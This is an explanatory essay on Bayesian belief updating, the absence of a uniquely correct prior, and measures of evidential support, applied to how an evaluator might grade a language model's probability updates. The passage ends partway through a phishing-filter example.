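# How to assess whether an AI system updates its beliefs correctly when no prior is uniquely correct

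## What updating on evidence is, and why no prior is uniquely correct

Belief updating means revising degrees of belief in response to evidence. Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A juror whose credence in the defendant's guilt moves from 0.3 to 0.7 after hearing a witness has updated. The standard way to judge whether that change was the right size comes from Bayesianism, a theory of rational credence that goes back to work by Thomas Bayes published in 1763. On this theory, the right size depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rivals do.

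The same question arises for AI systems, including large language models. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text, and generates text by repeatedly choosing one according to those probabilities. It has beliefs only in a thin sense. It can output a number when asked how likely rain is, and it assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as possible answers. An evaluator can treat either the stated number or the probability of "yes" as the model's credence without settling whether the model believes things as a person does.

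Given starting credences and a model of the evidence, Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move, so a system's updating can be checked much like its arithmetic. But the philosophers who tried to derive the starting credences from logic alone did not succeed.

### Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E. The prior, P(H), is the credence in H before E comes in. The posterior, P(H | E), which one reads as "the probability of H given E", is the credence afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

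P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the rival hypotheses. The formula follows in two lines from the definition of conditional probability and is mathematically uncontroversial. The substantive claim is that someone who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt their earlier P(H | E) as their new credence in H.

A factory example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* shows the arithmetic. Three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, and 4%, 2% and 4% of their items are faulty. An inspector picks up a faulty item from the day's output. Which machine made it? The priors are the machines' shares of the output: 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The likelihoods are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04. Prior times likelihood gives about 0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.02, which add up to 0.0333, and dividing each product by that sum gives posteriors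 of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. (Counting items gives the same answer. The machines turn out 40, 40 and 120 faulty items a day, and 120 out of 200 is 0.60.)

For comparing two hypotheses there is a handier form. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one divided by the likelihood under the other. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

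The odds that the item came from the third machine rather than the second start at 3 to 2. An item from the third machine is twice as likely to be faulty as one from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds become 3 to 1. This matches the posterior probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20.

Suppose another inspector knows the fault rates but not the production figures, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each machine. After seeing the same faulty item, her probabilities are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Both inspectors followed the rule and doubled their odds on the third machine against the second, but the first inspector now gives the third machine a probability of 0.60, while the other gives it 0.40.

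A factory's production figures can supply a prior, but most questions have no such record, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply a prior itself. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) regard updating by Bayes' rule as almost unassailable as a norm, but object that the Bayesian approach cannot describe how anyone arrives at a prior. They imagine a graduate student who assigns probability 1 to being among the best economists in the world. He fails his exams, updates correctly, and concludes that his professors are not smart enough to appreciate him. No evidence can change his mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies priors and his prior on being ordinary is zero.

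### Carnap's attempt at a logical prior

We could say the student was wrong if there were a single correct prior and he had a different one. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, a kind of partial entailment, which people can just see. Frank Ramsey replied that he did not see any such relations and would need an argument to believe they existed. Rudolf Carnap made the most sustained attempt to work out such a logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time on it from 1942 until his death in 1970.

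Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, distinguishes two meanings of "probability". Statistical probability is a frequency in the world, such as the share of a population with a certain blood group. Inductive probability is the degree of support that evidence gives a hypothesis, and Carnap thought one could find it by logical analysis and calculation, much as one checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If he was right, the prior is the degree of support a hypothesis has before any evidence, and it is the same for everybody.

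The traditional way to find that number is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle gives contradictory answers if the possibilities can be divided up in any way. Carnap's example is an urn in which every ball is blue, red or yellow. Nothing favours "blue" over "not blue", so blue gets 1/2, which leaves 1/4 each for red and yellow. But starting with "red" and "not red" gives red 1/2 instead. The principle therefore needs a fixed list of possibilities, and Carnap took his from the structure of a formal language.

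The smallest language that shows how this works has one predicate, F, and two objects, a and b. Suppose F means "passes inspection" and a and b are two parts from a new production line. A state description specifies whether each object is F, so there are four. A structure description specifies only how many objects are F, so there are three: two, one or none. One possible prior gives every state description the same probability. Another gives every structure description the same probability, then divides that probability equally among the state descriptions that belong to it.

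| State description | Equal weight on state descriptions | Equal weight on structure descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| a is F, b is F | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| a is F, b is not | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| a is not F, b is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| neither is F | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If part a passes, the probability that part b passes too depends on the prior. With equal weight on state descriptions, P(Fb | Fa) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2, the same as before a passed. Fitelson (2005) points out in *Inductive Logic* that the observed objects stay irrelevant to the next one however many of them are F. Under this prior, the parts are like tosses of a coin already known to be fair, where a run of heads doesn't change the probability of heads on the next toss. With equal weight on structure descriptions, P(Fb | Fa) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so one success makes the next more probable.

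Carnap considers four balls, each black or white, which gives sixteen state descriptions and five structure descriptions. If the first three balls are black, white and black, the structure weighting gives a probability of 3/5 that the fourth is black. If all three are black, it gives 4/5. The state weighting gives 1/2 in both cases. Carnap considered this decisive against the state weighting, which Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein had both put forward as the valid method. He argued that a reasonable method must let us learn from experience, so that, other things being equal, an event becomes more probable the more often similar events have happened.

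### Why logic does not fix the rate of learning

The trouble is that the demand to learn from experience leaves a great deal open. Carnap himself soon found that infinitely many consistent methods meet it. He arranged a family of them along a single parameter, λ (lambda), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the general formula. With two categories, F and not-F, and n_F cases of F among n observed objects, the probability that the next object is F is

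(n_F + λ/2) / (n + λ)

One can read λ as the number of imaginary observations, half of them F, that the reasoner starts with. Suppose ten parts in a row pass inspection. With λ = 2, which is the structure weighting, the probability that the eleventh passes is 11/12, or 0.917. With λ = 10 it is 15/20, or 0.75. The more imaginary observations there are, the less the same ten passes move the probability from 0.5. An infinite λ gives the state weighting, under which the reasoner never learns from observations. With λ = 0 the probability equals the observed frequency, so after a single pass the reasoner is certain that the next part will pass.

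A reasoner with λ = 10 needs fifty passes in a row to reach the 0.917 that a reasoner with λ = 2 reaches after ten, yet both follow Bayes' rule at every step. Every positive, finite λ corresponds to a prior over the line's long-run pass rate. λ = 2 spreads credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, and λ = 10 concentrates it around one half. The two reasoners appear to learn at different speeds because they started with different priors.

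Every positive, finite value of λ gives a method that satisfies the probability axioms, assigns no state description a prior of zero, treats individual objects alike and learns from experience, so these requirements don't single out one value. Predictive success can't settle the choice in advance either. Carnap observed that for any two inductive methods, there are some possible worlds in which bets based on one do better than bets based on the other. A low λ does well where things come in uniform batches, and a high λ does well where they behave like fair coins, but we need induction to find out which kind of world we live in. Fitelson reports that Carnap conceded that no value is best a priori. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, an instrument that its owner replaces when a better one turns up. He later preferred a more principled choice, tied to a theoretical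 framework chosen beforehand, but his later systems had more adjustable parameters.

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* proposes another way to narrow the choice of inductive method. An inductive method can be used to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if its own estimates rate it at least as accurate as any rival, and he argues that it would be unreasonable to adopt a method that is not immodest. Under certain assumptions, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method. That value is sometimes λ = 0, which leads to certainty after one observation, so Lewis concluded that the assumptions should be reconsidered.

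Even if λ were settled, someone would still have to choose the language. In Carnap's example of four balls, with blue in place of black, the prior probability that all four are white is 1/16 under the state weighting and 1/5 under the structure weighting. If blue is split into dark blue and light blue, these probabilities drop to 1/81 and 1/15, though nobody has learned anything about white balls. Carnap's remedy was to apply the method to only one division, made up of all the properties that investigators can distinguish, or wish to distinguish for the purpose at hand. This restores consistency but leaves the choice of division to the investigator, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of deriving the prior from logic.

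Adding an unrelated predicate also changes the probabilities. With two objects and F as the only predicate, the structure weighting gives a probability of 2/3 that one object is F, given that the other is. In Fitelson's worked example, which has a second predicate, G, the probability is 3/5, even though no one has observed anything about G. Carnap later required that adding new families of predicates leave existing values unchanged, which solves the problem with G but not the one with shades of blue.

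In an example from Nelson Goodman, ninety-nine marbles are drawn from a bowl by VE day (the end of the war in Europe), and all of them are red. A marble is S if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red, so all ninety-nine are also S. A method that considers only the logical form of sentences must therefore treat the evidence as supporting "marble 100 is red" and "marble 100 is S" equally. But marble 100 is drawn after VE day, so if it is S, it is not red. The method needs something other than logical form to justify using "red" rather than S to predict the next marble.

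Carnap had a defence of indifference as a logical principle: a statement of equal probability asserts nothing about the facts, he said, only that the evidence bears in the same way on each possibility. Fitelson's objection seems right to me­thodologists of a less logicist bent: to know that the evidence favours neither of two possibilities, one already needs a measure of how strongly evidence supports each, and that measure was the thing under construction. (His own alternative, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2006), does without logical probability altogether.)

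### Other candidates for a privileged prior

Carnap's programme was one way of defending a single correct prior, and its failure does not by itself sink the rest.

Indifference is more defensible than its paradoxes suggest. Carnap imagines someone who knows that a die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which face. Giving each face 1/6 would be a foolish forecast of frequencies, since they will certainly be unequal, but it is a sensible guide to betting because any other assignment would favour some face for no reason. Hardly anyone disputes the result for dice, cards and roulette wheels, where the list of cases is given. Outside games of chance the list is not given, and the result can depend on how we describe the problem. Suppose a liquid's specific volume lies between 1 and 3. Indifference over volume makes 2 the halfway point. But density is 1 divided by specific volume, and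 indifference over density puts the halfway point at a volume of 1.5. Keynes tried to confine the principle to cases that cannot be split further, which rules out continuous quantities. He suggested cutting a line into a finite number of segments, but this leaves the choice of number open. Gilboa and colleagues add that for a question such as whether a war is coming, people know far too much to treat "war" and "no war" as symmetrical and far too little to derive a probability from past frequencies. They think most real decisions are like this.

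Maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed from the 1950s on, extends indifference to cases where one has some information. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and equals minus the sum of p × log p over the possibilities. Jaynes advised writing down what one knows as constraints and then choosing the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies them, so as not to assume more than one knows. If all you know about a die is that its throws average 4.5 rather than the usual 3.5, the method gives probabilities that rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six. This improves on plain indifference, which cannot use the average. But with no constraints, the method gives equal weights to whatever list of possibilities it starts from, so the probability of blue in the urn example is still 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on another. It gives each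 of Carnap's four state descriptions 1/4, which is the prior under which past observations never change predictions about new ones. For continuous quantities, the user must first choose a background measure, which raises the same choice between volume and density.

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of the early 1960s replaces lists of cases with computer programs. The prior probability of a sequence of data is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when fed random bits. A program that is n bits long contributes 2 to the power −n, so each extra bit halves its weight, and data with short explanations get high priors. This makes the old preference for simple hypotheses precise. If any computable process generates the data, predictions from Solomonoff's prior provably converge on the probabilities of that process. No result this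 general holds for Carnap's methods. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that any inductive method meeting a certain condition of computability will never become convinced of some computable regularity, even though every observation fits it.

Solomonoff's prior is so broad that it can't be computed exactly, only approximated. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, which matters more here. Program lengths on two universal computers differ by at most a constant, the length of the program that makes one imitate the other. Defenders stress that this constant doesn't grow with the data, but it can be arbitrarily large, and a difference of only 20 bits changes a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about a million. One can build a universal computer on which any chosen hypothesis, including Goodman's S, has a very short program. Some machines do seem more natural than others, but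 turning that impression into a criterion raises the same problem as choosing a language.

The uniqueness thesis holds that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in any proposition rational, whether or not anyone can calculate it. It gives no method for finding that credence. Roger White defended the thesis in 2005 with an argument that has some force. Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted both belief in guilt and belief in innocence. Then a juror who studied the file would seem no better placed than one who took a pill that induces one of the two beliefs at random, since both would end up with a permitted belief. White considers this absurd and concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

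Permissivists, who hold that several priors can be reasonable, reply that the juror does not pick at random. She applies standards about how far to trust simple stories or how quickly to generalise, and by those standards only one verdict is correct, whereas the pill's verdict is independent of them. The evidence does not determine which standards she should use, however, as λ clearly illustrates. Even if the uniqueness thesis is true, it is of little practical use to an evaluator, because it guarantees that a right answer exists without identifying it. The proposed methods for finding that answer depend on a partition, a language or a machine.

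Permissivism comes in degrees. Some subjective Bayesians accept any credences that obey the probability axioms, and some objective Bayesians, including the early Carnap, accept only one set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places most Bayesians somewhere in between. The middle position is more attractive because it lets a person accept both λ = 2 and λ = 10 as sensible for a new production line while rejecting λ = 0, infinite λ, and the graduate student's prior. Gilboa and colleagues argue that when information is scarce, insisting on any single prior may itself be irrational, and two of them have developed a decision theory in which a reasoner holds a set of priors at once.

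### Two systems, two posteriors

Suppose an evaluator tells two language models that the first ten parts off a new production line all passed inspection, and asks each for the probability that the eleventh will pass. One model outputs 0.917 and the other 0.75. More parts would tend to bring the two figures together, but the evaluator has only these ten. If the models started from the priors with λ = 2 and λ = 10 respectively, both updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and marking either one wrong would amount to marking its prior wrong. But because the evaluator sees only the outputs, it can't tell whether a model that outputs 0.75 updated correctly from the λ = 10 prior or moved much less than it should have from the λ = 2 prior.

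## How evidence supports a hypothesis relative to a probability model

An evaluator who doesn't know a system's prior can still ask how much the evidence should have changed the system's belief. In the 1962 edition of his main book on probability, Carnap distinguished a hypothesis's "firmness", which is its probability given the evidence, from its "increase in firmness", which is the amount by which new evidence raises that probability. Nearly all of the book is about firmness, but Branden Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* is about increase in firmness.

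Evidence can strengthen the case for a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) illustrates this with the results of 1,682,504 mammograms from 2007 to 2013. The result was abnormal in 86.9% of the cases where the woman had cancer and in 11.1% of the cases where she did not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 7.8 in favour of cancer, which is fairly strong evidence. But only about 0.6% of the mammograms came from women with cancer, and of the 194,668 abnormal results, only 8,529, or about 4%, came from women with cancer. A woman with an abnormal result has more reason to worry than before, but she still very probably doesn't have cancer.

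Philosophers use "confirms" in two senses, which Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, call absolute confirmation (the hypothesis is now highly probable) and incremental confirmation (the evidence made it more probable). From here on, "confirms" is used in the incremental sense, so evidence can confirm a hypothesis that remains improbable.

### Fitelson's three-place relation

Carnap wanted confirmation to relate evidence E to a hypothesis H, just as entailment relates premises to a conclusion. Fitelson adds a third element, a probability model M, which is a set of propositions with a probability function over them. E confirms H relative to M if P(H | E) is greater than P(H) according to M's probabilities. Once we specify M, we can calculate whether E confirms H without first finding the one true prior. But the result applies to the world only if M fits it.

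His first example is a card drawn from a well-shuffled standard deck. The evidence is that the card is a 10 or a jack, and the hypothesis is that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king). Four of the twelve face cards are jacks, so P(E | H) is 1/3. Four of the other forty cards are tens, so P(E | not-H) is 1/10. The likelihood ratio is (1/3)/(1/10), or about 3.33. The evidence raises the probability of a face card from 12/52, about 0.23, to 4/8, or 0.50.

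Entailment does not depend on how the dealer picked the card. If you know that it is the ace of spades, you can conclude that it is a spade, even if the deck is rigged. But how strongly "10 or jack" supports "face card" does depend on the deck. If the dealer is using a 32-card piquet deck, which has no card below the seven, only twenty cards are not face cards, and the likelihood ratio drops to (1/3)/(1/5), or 1.67. If someone has taken out the jacks, "10 or jack" rules out a face card.

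Fitelson therefore includes the process that produced the evidence in his bridge principle, the rule that takes us from a mathematical fact about M to a claim about real evidence. An observer knows that E supports H, other things being equal, if she knows three things:

1. E is true, which she learned by observing the outcome of some chance process.
2. E confirms H in the model M, which she can work out by calculation.
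3. M is a correct model of that process, which she can only know from experience.

A pregnancy test fits this pattern. Someone administers a reliable test properly, and the result is positive. In the correct model of the test, a positive result is much more likely if the woman is pregnant than if she is not. Anyone who knows this knows that the result supports the hypothesis that she is pregnant.

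Under Carnap's bridge principle, if the logical probability of H on E is 3/4, then someone who knows E and nothing else is justified in believing H to degree 3/4. Fitelson has two objections to keeping this principle once M can be any model. First, people would have to take their credences from models that might have nothing to do with them or with the world. Second, it is unclear what knowing E "and nothing else" means, since anyone who knows E can also know whatever follows from it. Fitelson's own principle does not specify how confident the observer should end up, so it needs neither a logical prior nor the "nothing else" clause.

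### Judging the change without agreeing on the starting point

The likelihood ratio is useful to an evaluator because it can be the same for systems that start from very different credences. Suppose she gives three language models the error rates for mammograms and tells them that a patient's result was abnormal. One raises its probability of cancer from 0.6% to 4.5%. Another starts at 1.2%, perhaps because it assumes an older patient, and moves to nearly 9%. Both multiplied their odds by 7.8, as the error rates require. The third moves from 0.6% to 87%, multiplying its odds by about 1,100. It has probably mistaken the share of cancers that the test detects for the probability of cancer given a positive test. The evaluator can mark this update as wrong without deciding how common cancer is among such patients.

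Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are often easier to work with. On this scale, a Bayesian update adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here ln 7.8, or about 2.05, whatever the system's prior probability. Fitelson uses the same quantity, log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)], to measure how strongly E confirms H.

He is cautious about relying on such numbers. He thinks the most objective claims are that E supports H, counts against it, or does neither, and his bridge principle covers only these claims. An evaluator who grades the size of an update needs two further assumptions.

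The first assumption is that a system ought to update by Bayes' rule. Eagle points out that support is a relation that holds at a single time, and that someone could accept the whole Bayesian account of support but reject Bayes' rule as a way to update beliefs. Most Bayesians accept both the account and the rule.

The other is that the likelihoods do not themselves depend on a prior. Suppose a die is either fair or biased, and a biased die favours either the one or the six. It shows the favoured face with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 2/15. Someone rolls a one. If a biased die is equally likely to favour either face, it shows a one with probability 0.233, against 0.167 for a fair die, so the roll supports bias by 1.4 to 1. But if 90% of biased dice favour the six, the probability drops to 0.153, and the same roll supports fairness. "Biased" is what Eagle calls an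 umbrella hypothesis, a mixture of more specific hypotheses, and its likelihood depends on how they are weighted. Two people who disagree about the weights can therefore disagree even about the direction of the update. The mammogram case avoids this problem as long as everyone accepts the same two error rates.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Fitelson uses another card example to distinguish his measure from a popular rival. The evidence is that the card is an ace. One hypothesis is that it is the ace of spades or the ace of diamonds, and the other is that it is the ace of clubs. Both hypotheses entail that the card is an ace, so both have a likelihood of 1. If the card is neither the ace of spades nor the ace of diamonds, two of the remaining fifty cards are aces, so the likelihood ratio for the first hypothesis is 1/(2/50), or 25. If the card is not the ace of clubs, three of the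 remaining fifty-one are aces, so the ratio for the second is 1/(3/51), or 17.

| Measure of support from "ace" | Ace of spades or diamonds | Ace of clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, P(E given H) / P(E given not-H) | 25 | 17 |
| Ratio measure, P(H given E) / P(H) | 13 | 13 |
| Difference measure, P(H given E) − P(H) | 0.46 | 0.23 |

All three rows describe the same pair of correct updates, from 2/52 to 1/2 and from 1/52 to 1/4, but they differ on which hypothesis the ace supports more. Fitelson thinks it supports "spades or diamonds" more, which matches the results of the likelihood ratio and the difference measure. On the ratio measure, the ace supports both hypotheses equally.

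The ratio measure has some merit. Peter Milne, who defended it in 1996, argued that if two theories both entail the evidence, the evidence itself gives no reason to prefer one of them. That is true of the ace in one sense, because the odds between "spades or diamonds" and "clubs" were 2 to 1 before anyone saw an ace and did not change afterwards.

But in other cases the ratio measure assigns less support to a hypothesis that the evidence proves than to one that remains improbable. Eagle discusses an example from Fitelson (2007), *Likelihoodism, Bayesianism, and relational confirmation*, in which the evidence is that a card drawn from a standard deck is a spade. This proves that the card is black, but raises the probability that it is the ace of spades only from 1/52 to 1/13. The ratio measure nevertheless gives 2 for "black" and 4 for "ace of spades". The likelihood ratio ranks them correctly,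 with 4.25 for "ace of spades" and infinity for "black". The difference measure can make the same kind of error. If the card is a heart, this proves that it is not a club, yet the difference is only 0.25 because "not a club" was already probable. The difference is 0.58 for "a heart, but not a face card", which the evidence leaves uncertain.

Because of these cases, Fitelson requires any measure to take its highest value whenever the evidence entails the hypothesis, its lowest whenever the evidence rules the hypothesis out, and zero when the two are independent. He finds that only two of the proposed measures comply. Of these, only the log likelihood ratio also respects the idea that if one piece of evidence leaves a hypothesis more probable than another does, it confirms the hypothesis at least as much. He doesn't claim to have proved that no other measure could pass. Such a proof would need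 continuity assumptions that he considers unmotivated.

Hájek and Joyce describe a more relaxed position, held by Joyce, that the measures suit different questions and don't compete. For example, Ellen is a randomly chosen citizen of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the hypothesis is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist would make the hypothesis certain, as would learning that she is a Catholic, so the two facts are equally good evidence when measured by how much they raise its present probability. But the hypothesis depends far more on whether she is a Baptist, because its probability would fall to 0.2 if she turned out not to be one and stay at about 0.99 if she turned out not to be a Catholic.

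An evaluator of updating can accept Joyce's pluralism and still have good reason to use the log likelihood ratio, because that is the amount a system should add to its log odds. The choice of measure affects which mistakes look serious. For example, if evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.33, as in the first card example, a system that starts at 0.50 should move to 0.77, and one that starts at 0.99 should move to 0.997. Suppose the first system moves only to 0.65 and the second stays at 0.99. The first system's error is larger in probability, at 12 percentage points compared with less than one, but in log odds it made about half of the required move while the second system made none.

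### What background assumptions do

An urn holds two red and two black balls, and the first two draws are both red. If the person drawing puts each ball back, the first two draws have no bearing on the next one. If she keeps them out, the next ball is certain to be black. Eagle uses this example to show why no theory of support can work from the evidence and the hypothesis alone. The sentences stating them are the same in both cases, but how much the evidence supports the hypothesis depends on whether the balls are replaced.

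The best-known illustration involves ravens. It seems obvious that seeing a black raven supports the generalisation that all ravens are black, at least a little. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good described a situation in which it does the opposite. (His birds were crows, but the debate he was joining was about ravens.) We know that we live in one of two worlds:

| | Black ravens | White ravens | Other birds |
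|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| World 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose someone picks a bird at random from all the birds, and it is a black raven. The probability of this is 100/1,000,100 in world 1, about 0.0001, and 1,000/1,001,001 in world 2, about 0.001. So the sighting favours world 2, where not all ravens are black, by about 10 to 1. If we began with equal credence in the two worlds, our credence that all ravens are black should drop from 0.5 to about 0.09.

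The result depends on how the bird was chosen. Suppose someone picks a raven at random and looks at its colour. It is certain to be black in world 1 and has a probability of 1,000/1,001 of being black in world 2, so seeing a black raven now favours world 1 by a factor of 1.001. If she instead looks for a black raven and is certain to find one in either world, finding one favours neither. A prompt that mentions only the sighting of a black raven leaves open which of the three likelihood ratios is right, so a system can reason sensibly and still use the wrong one.

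Hájek and Joyce vary the background in other ways, using random draws from a flock of 1,000 birds. In one example, the flock contains either 950 ravens, 949 of them black, or only 10 ravens, all of them black. Drawing a black raven is about 95 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is evidence against "all ravens are black". In another example, 900 birds are black ravens and the other 100 are white birds of unknown species. The probability of drawing a black raven is the same whether or not all ravens are black, so drawing one is not evidence either way. Drawing a white bird that turns out not to be a raven does support the generalisation, because it removes a possible counterexample.

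In more ordinary models, seeing a black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black, as intuition suggests. In Eagle's example, meeting a raven gives no information about how many ravens are black, and the share of black ravens is equally likely to be none, a third, two thirds or all. Seeing one black raven then doubles the probability that all ravens are black, from 0.25 to 0.50.

Carl Hempel, who first raised the puzzles about ravens, wanted to leave background knowledge out of confirmation. Good answered that a theory which ignores what people know is of little use to science. An evaluator also has reason to side with Good, because any system she tests will bring some background knowledge to the question. Unless she specifies that background, she can't tell whether an unexpected update comes from bad reasoning or from different assumptions about how the evidence arose.

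### Norton's local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, goes further and denies that there is any universal logic of support. He compares two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all of them do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all of them do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth after measuring a few samples, while the one about wax is weak. The reason is a fact of chemistry. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.)

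We could try to repair the general rule by restricting it to things that are uniform in the relevant respect. Norton replies that we have no general account of what makes things uniform in this way, except that the rule works on them. A rule specific enough to license a particular inference depends on facts that hold only in some domains, so no rule that holds everywhere can license one. Norton summarizes this as "All induction is local," and he calls the fact that licenses an induction its material postulate.

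Norton's theory helps explain why Carnap could not find a best value of λ, the number that sets how fast a reasoner generalises. What we know about elements favours a very low λ for the melting point of bismuth, while what we know about wax favours a higher λ for the melting point of wax.

Norton rejects Bayesianism, among other theories, because it treats the probability calculus as a template into which people insert their degrees of belief. But the third condition in Fitelson's bridge principle, that M is correct for the process in question, is the kind of local fact Norton demands. Eagle, who adopts the three-place view, concedes that what a piece of evidence supports always depends on background facts. He thinks a general theory can still describe how evidence, hypothesis and background fit together, and that the way to answer Norton is to show that Norton's cases fit this theory.

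In later work, Norton argues that background facts can also rule out representing a situation with probabilities at all. If he is right, then for some questions an evaluator has no correct likelihood ratio to compare a system with, and any precise-looking standard would be her own invention. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden, 2021) discusses a challenge to Norton's theory from Richard Dawid, who adapted one of Norton's thought experiments to describe inductions that seem reasonable although no local fact is available to justify them.

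### How anyone knows that the model is correct

The weakest point in Fitelson's proposal is its requirement that the observer know M is correct. Fitelson acknowledges that he has not explained what makes a probability model correct for a chance process, or how anyone could come to know that it is. He also recognizes that if this knowledge must rest on evidence, it could lead to a regress.

To check that the card deck is standard, an observer might draw a card, put it back, shuffle, and repeat this 520 times. She expects about 80 tens and jacks, and gets 83. This supports the claim that M is correct, but only relative to a second model, in which the shuffling is thorough and each draw is independent of the last. To support that second model with evidence she needs a third, and so on. Hájek and Joyce find this regress in Carnap's suggestion that experience might settle the value of λ, because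 no one can use his method to work out how data bear on λ without first choosing a value for it.

Norton's theory offers one way to end the regress of justification. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, summarises it as the claim that local facts justify the inductive rules, and that facts, unlike beliefs, are not the kind of thing that needs justifying. This may explain why an induction is good, but it is less help to someone who has to know that it is good. Norton says that a fact licenses an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it, but an evaluator has to know the fact to use it in marking an answer.

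Eagle accepts that any usable inductive practice has to start from some assumptions. He suggests that some of them may be justified by default, or that people may acquire them from a scientific community and justify them later by their results. He values an explicit probability model because it lets others see and dispute the assumptions.

The regress is more serious for an evaluator in some cases than in others. If she filled the urn and drew the balls herself, doubts about M are far-fetched. With a medical test, she depends on published error rates and on the assumption that they apply to this patient. With a question such as whether a war will start next year, it isn't clear what the chance process is, let alone which model of it is correct. Fitelson's examples are cards and diagnostic tests, and his principle is most convincing for these.

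### Whether support must rest on someone's credences

Subjective Bayesians have a more basic objection. They hold that the probabilities in a theory of confirmation are always somebody's credences, so E supports H only for a particular person, given the credences she has, used to have, or would have in other circumstances. On this view, E cannot support H relative to a probability model that nobody believes.

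Fitelson answers with the pregnancy test. If the woman already knows that the result was positive (E), her credence in E is 1. Her P(H | E) then equals her P(H), so by her present credences the result does not confirm that she is pregnant (H). Yet the result is plainly evidence that she is pregnant, whether or not she knows the result. Fitelson concludes that support can depend on facts about the test that need not be reflected in anyone's credences, and he is content with this. He does not deny that there is also a subjective kind of support, but he thinks his theory is most interesting when it concerns the objective kind.

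This difficulty is known as the problem of old evidence. In the standard example, Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 partly because it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A subjectivist can try to save her view by asking what credences a person would have had without the old evidence. Eagle recounts a counterexample by Patrick Maher, in which Mr Schreiber writes popular novels and takes their popularity as a sign that they matter to literature. If he did not know that his books were popular, he would share the view of many unsuccessful novelists that the public has terrible taste, and he would take popularity as a sign of worthlessness. So the credences he would have had without that knowledge do not reflect how he weighs the evidence now.

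Fitelson's reply works well against any view that ties support to a person's present credences. It is less effective against a subjectivist who says that anyone who endorses the model M is expressing their own credence. To answer the subjectivist, Fitelson would need the account of correctness that he left out.

Old evidence is also a practical problem in testing language models. A model that learned about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit during training may already have counted it in its credence in general relativity, so if an evaluator mentions the anomaly in a prompt and the credence hardly moves, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To find out how much weight the model gives the anomaly, the evaluator would have to ask how probable it is with and without the theory, or make up a case that the model can't have seen before.

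## Choosing the reference model and the range of acceptable answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to test how a language model updates on security alerts. She describes an email a company received and asks how likely it is to be phishing, a fraudulent message meant to steal passwords or money. She then adds that the company's filter flagged the email and asks again. To mark the second answer, she must choose a reference model, the probability model against which she judges the system.

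### Writing the model down first

She can do this in five steps.

1. List the hypotheses. Here there are two, phishing and harmless, and she has to decide where unwanted advertising belongs.
2. State how the evidence arose and how it came to be in the prompt. The company ran one filter on the email, and the prompt would have mentioned the result whatever it was.
3. Obtain the likelihoods. The filter flags 60% of phishing emails and, depending on the department, between 3% and 12% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio between 5 and 20.
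4. Decide which priors to admit. The company's records put the share of phishing at 1% to 5%, depending on the month.
5. Write all of this down, along with the answers that will count as acceptable, before seeing any of the system's answers.

The second step is easy to skip. In a footnote, Gilboa and colleagues recall the statistician Leonard Savage's principle that a state of the world should resolve all uncertainty, so it must also cover whatever one knows about how the information was obtained. They add that everyday theoretical work often ignores this. Suppose the filter flags 6% of harmless emails, so that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose the company ran ten such filters, independent of one another, and the AI system is told only that "a filter" flagged the email. Almost any phishing email would be flagged by at least one of the ten, but so would 46% of harmless ones,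 which lowers the ratio to about 2.2.

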